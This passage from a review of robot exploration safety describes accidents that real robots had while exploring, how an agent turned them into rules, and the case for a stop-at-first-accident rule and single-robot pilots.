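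Two projects covered earlier used physical limits on real robots, but those limits never had to contain a policy that sought out the unknown. Yin and colleagues' robot arm stayed close to familiar actions during play, and the humanoid policies of Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues sought reward.

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports minor accidents that happened while real robots explored. Its agent controls robots by writing programs, and it turns each mistake into a rule for later programs. One robot swung the rear of its base into a cabinet while turning on the spot, and from then on the agent checked the area that the base would sweep. The same robot overloaded its wrist and stopped while lifting a bucket from a squat, which the operator fixed by having it stand up first. A Franka arm moved into an unusual posture and hit a camera with its elbow. The agent then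 avoided such postures and recalibrated the camera on its own. These rules prevent repeats, but the first accident still has to be mild enough for the robot to continue.

A stop rule, which ends the deployment at the first accident, can limit how many accidents happen. If a new policy has a 10% chance of an accident in each episode, 100 episodes would produce ten accidents on average without the rule, but at most one with it. The rule assumes that someone notices the accident at once and that a single accident is tolerable, so it does not help with slow wear in a gearbox or a fatal first crash. If ten robots run the same policy in parallel, several may have the accident before anyone can stop them, so a new policy should run on one robot first.
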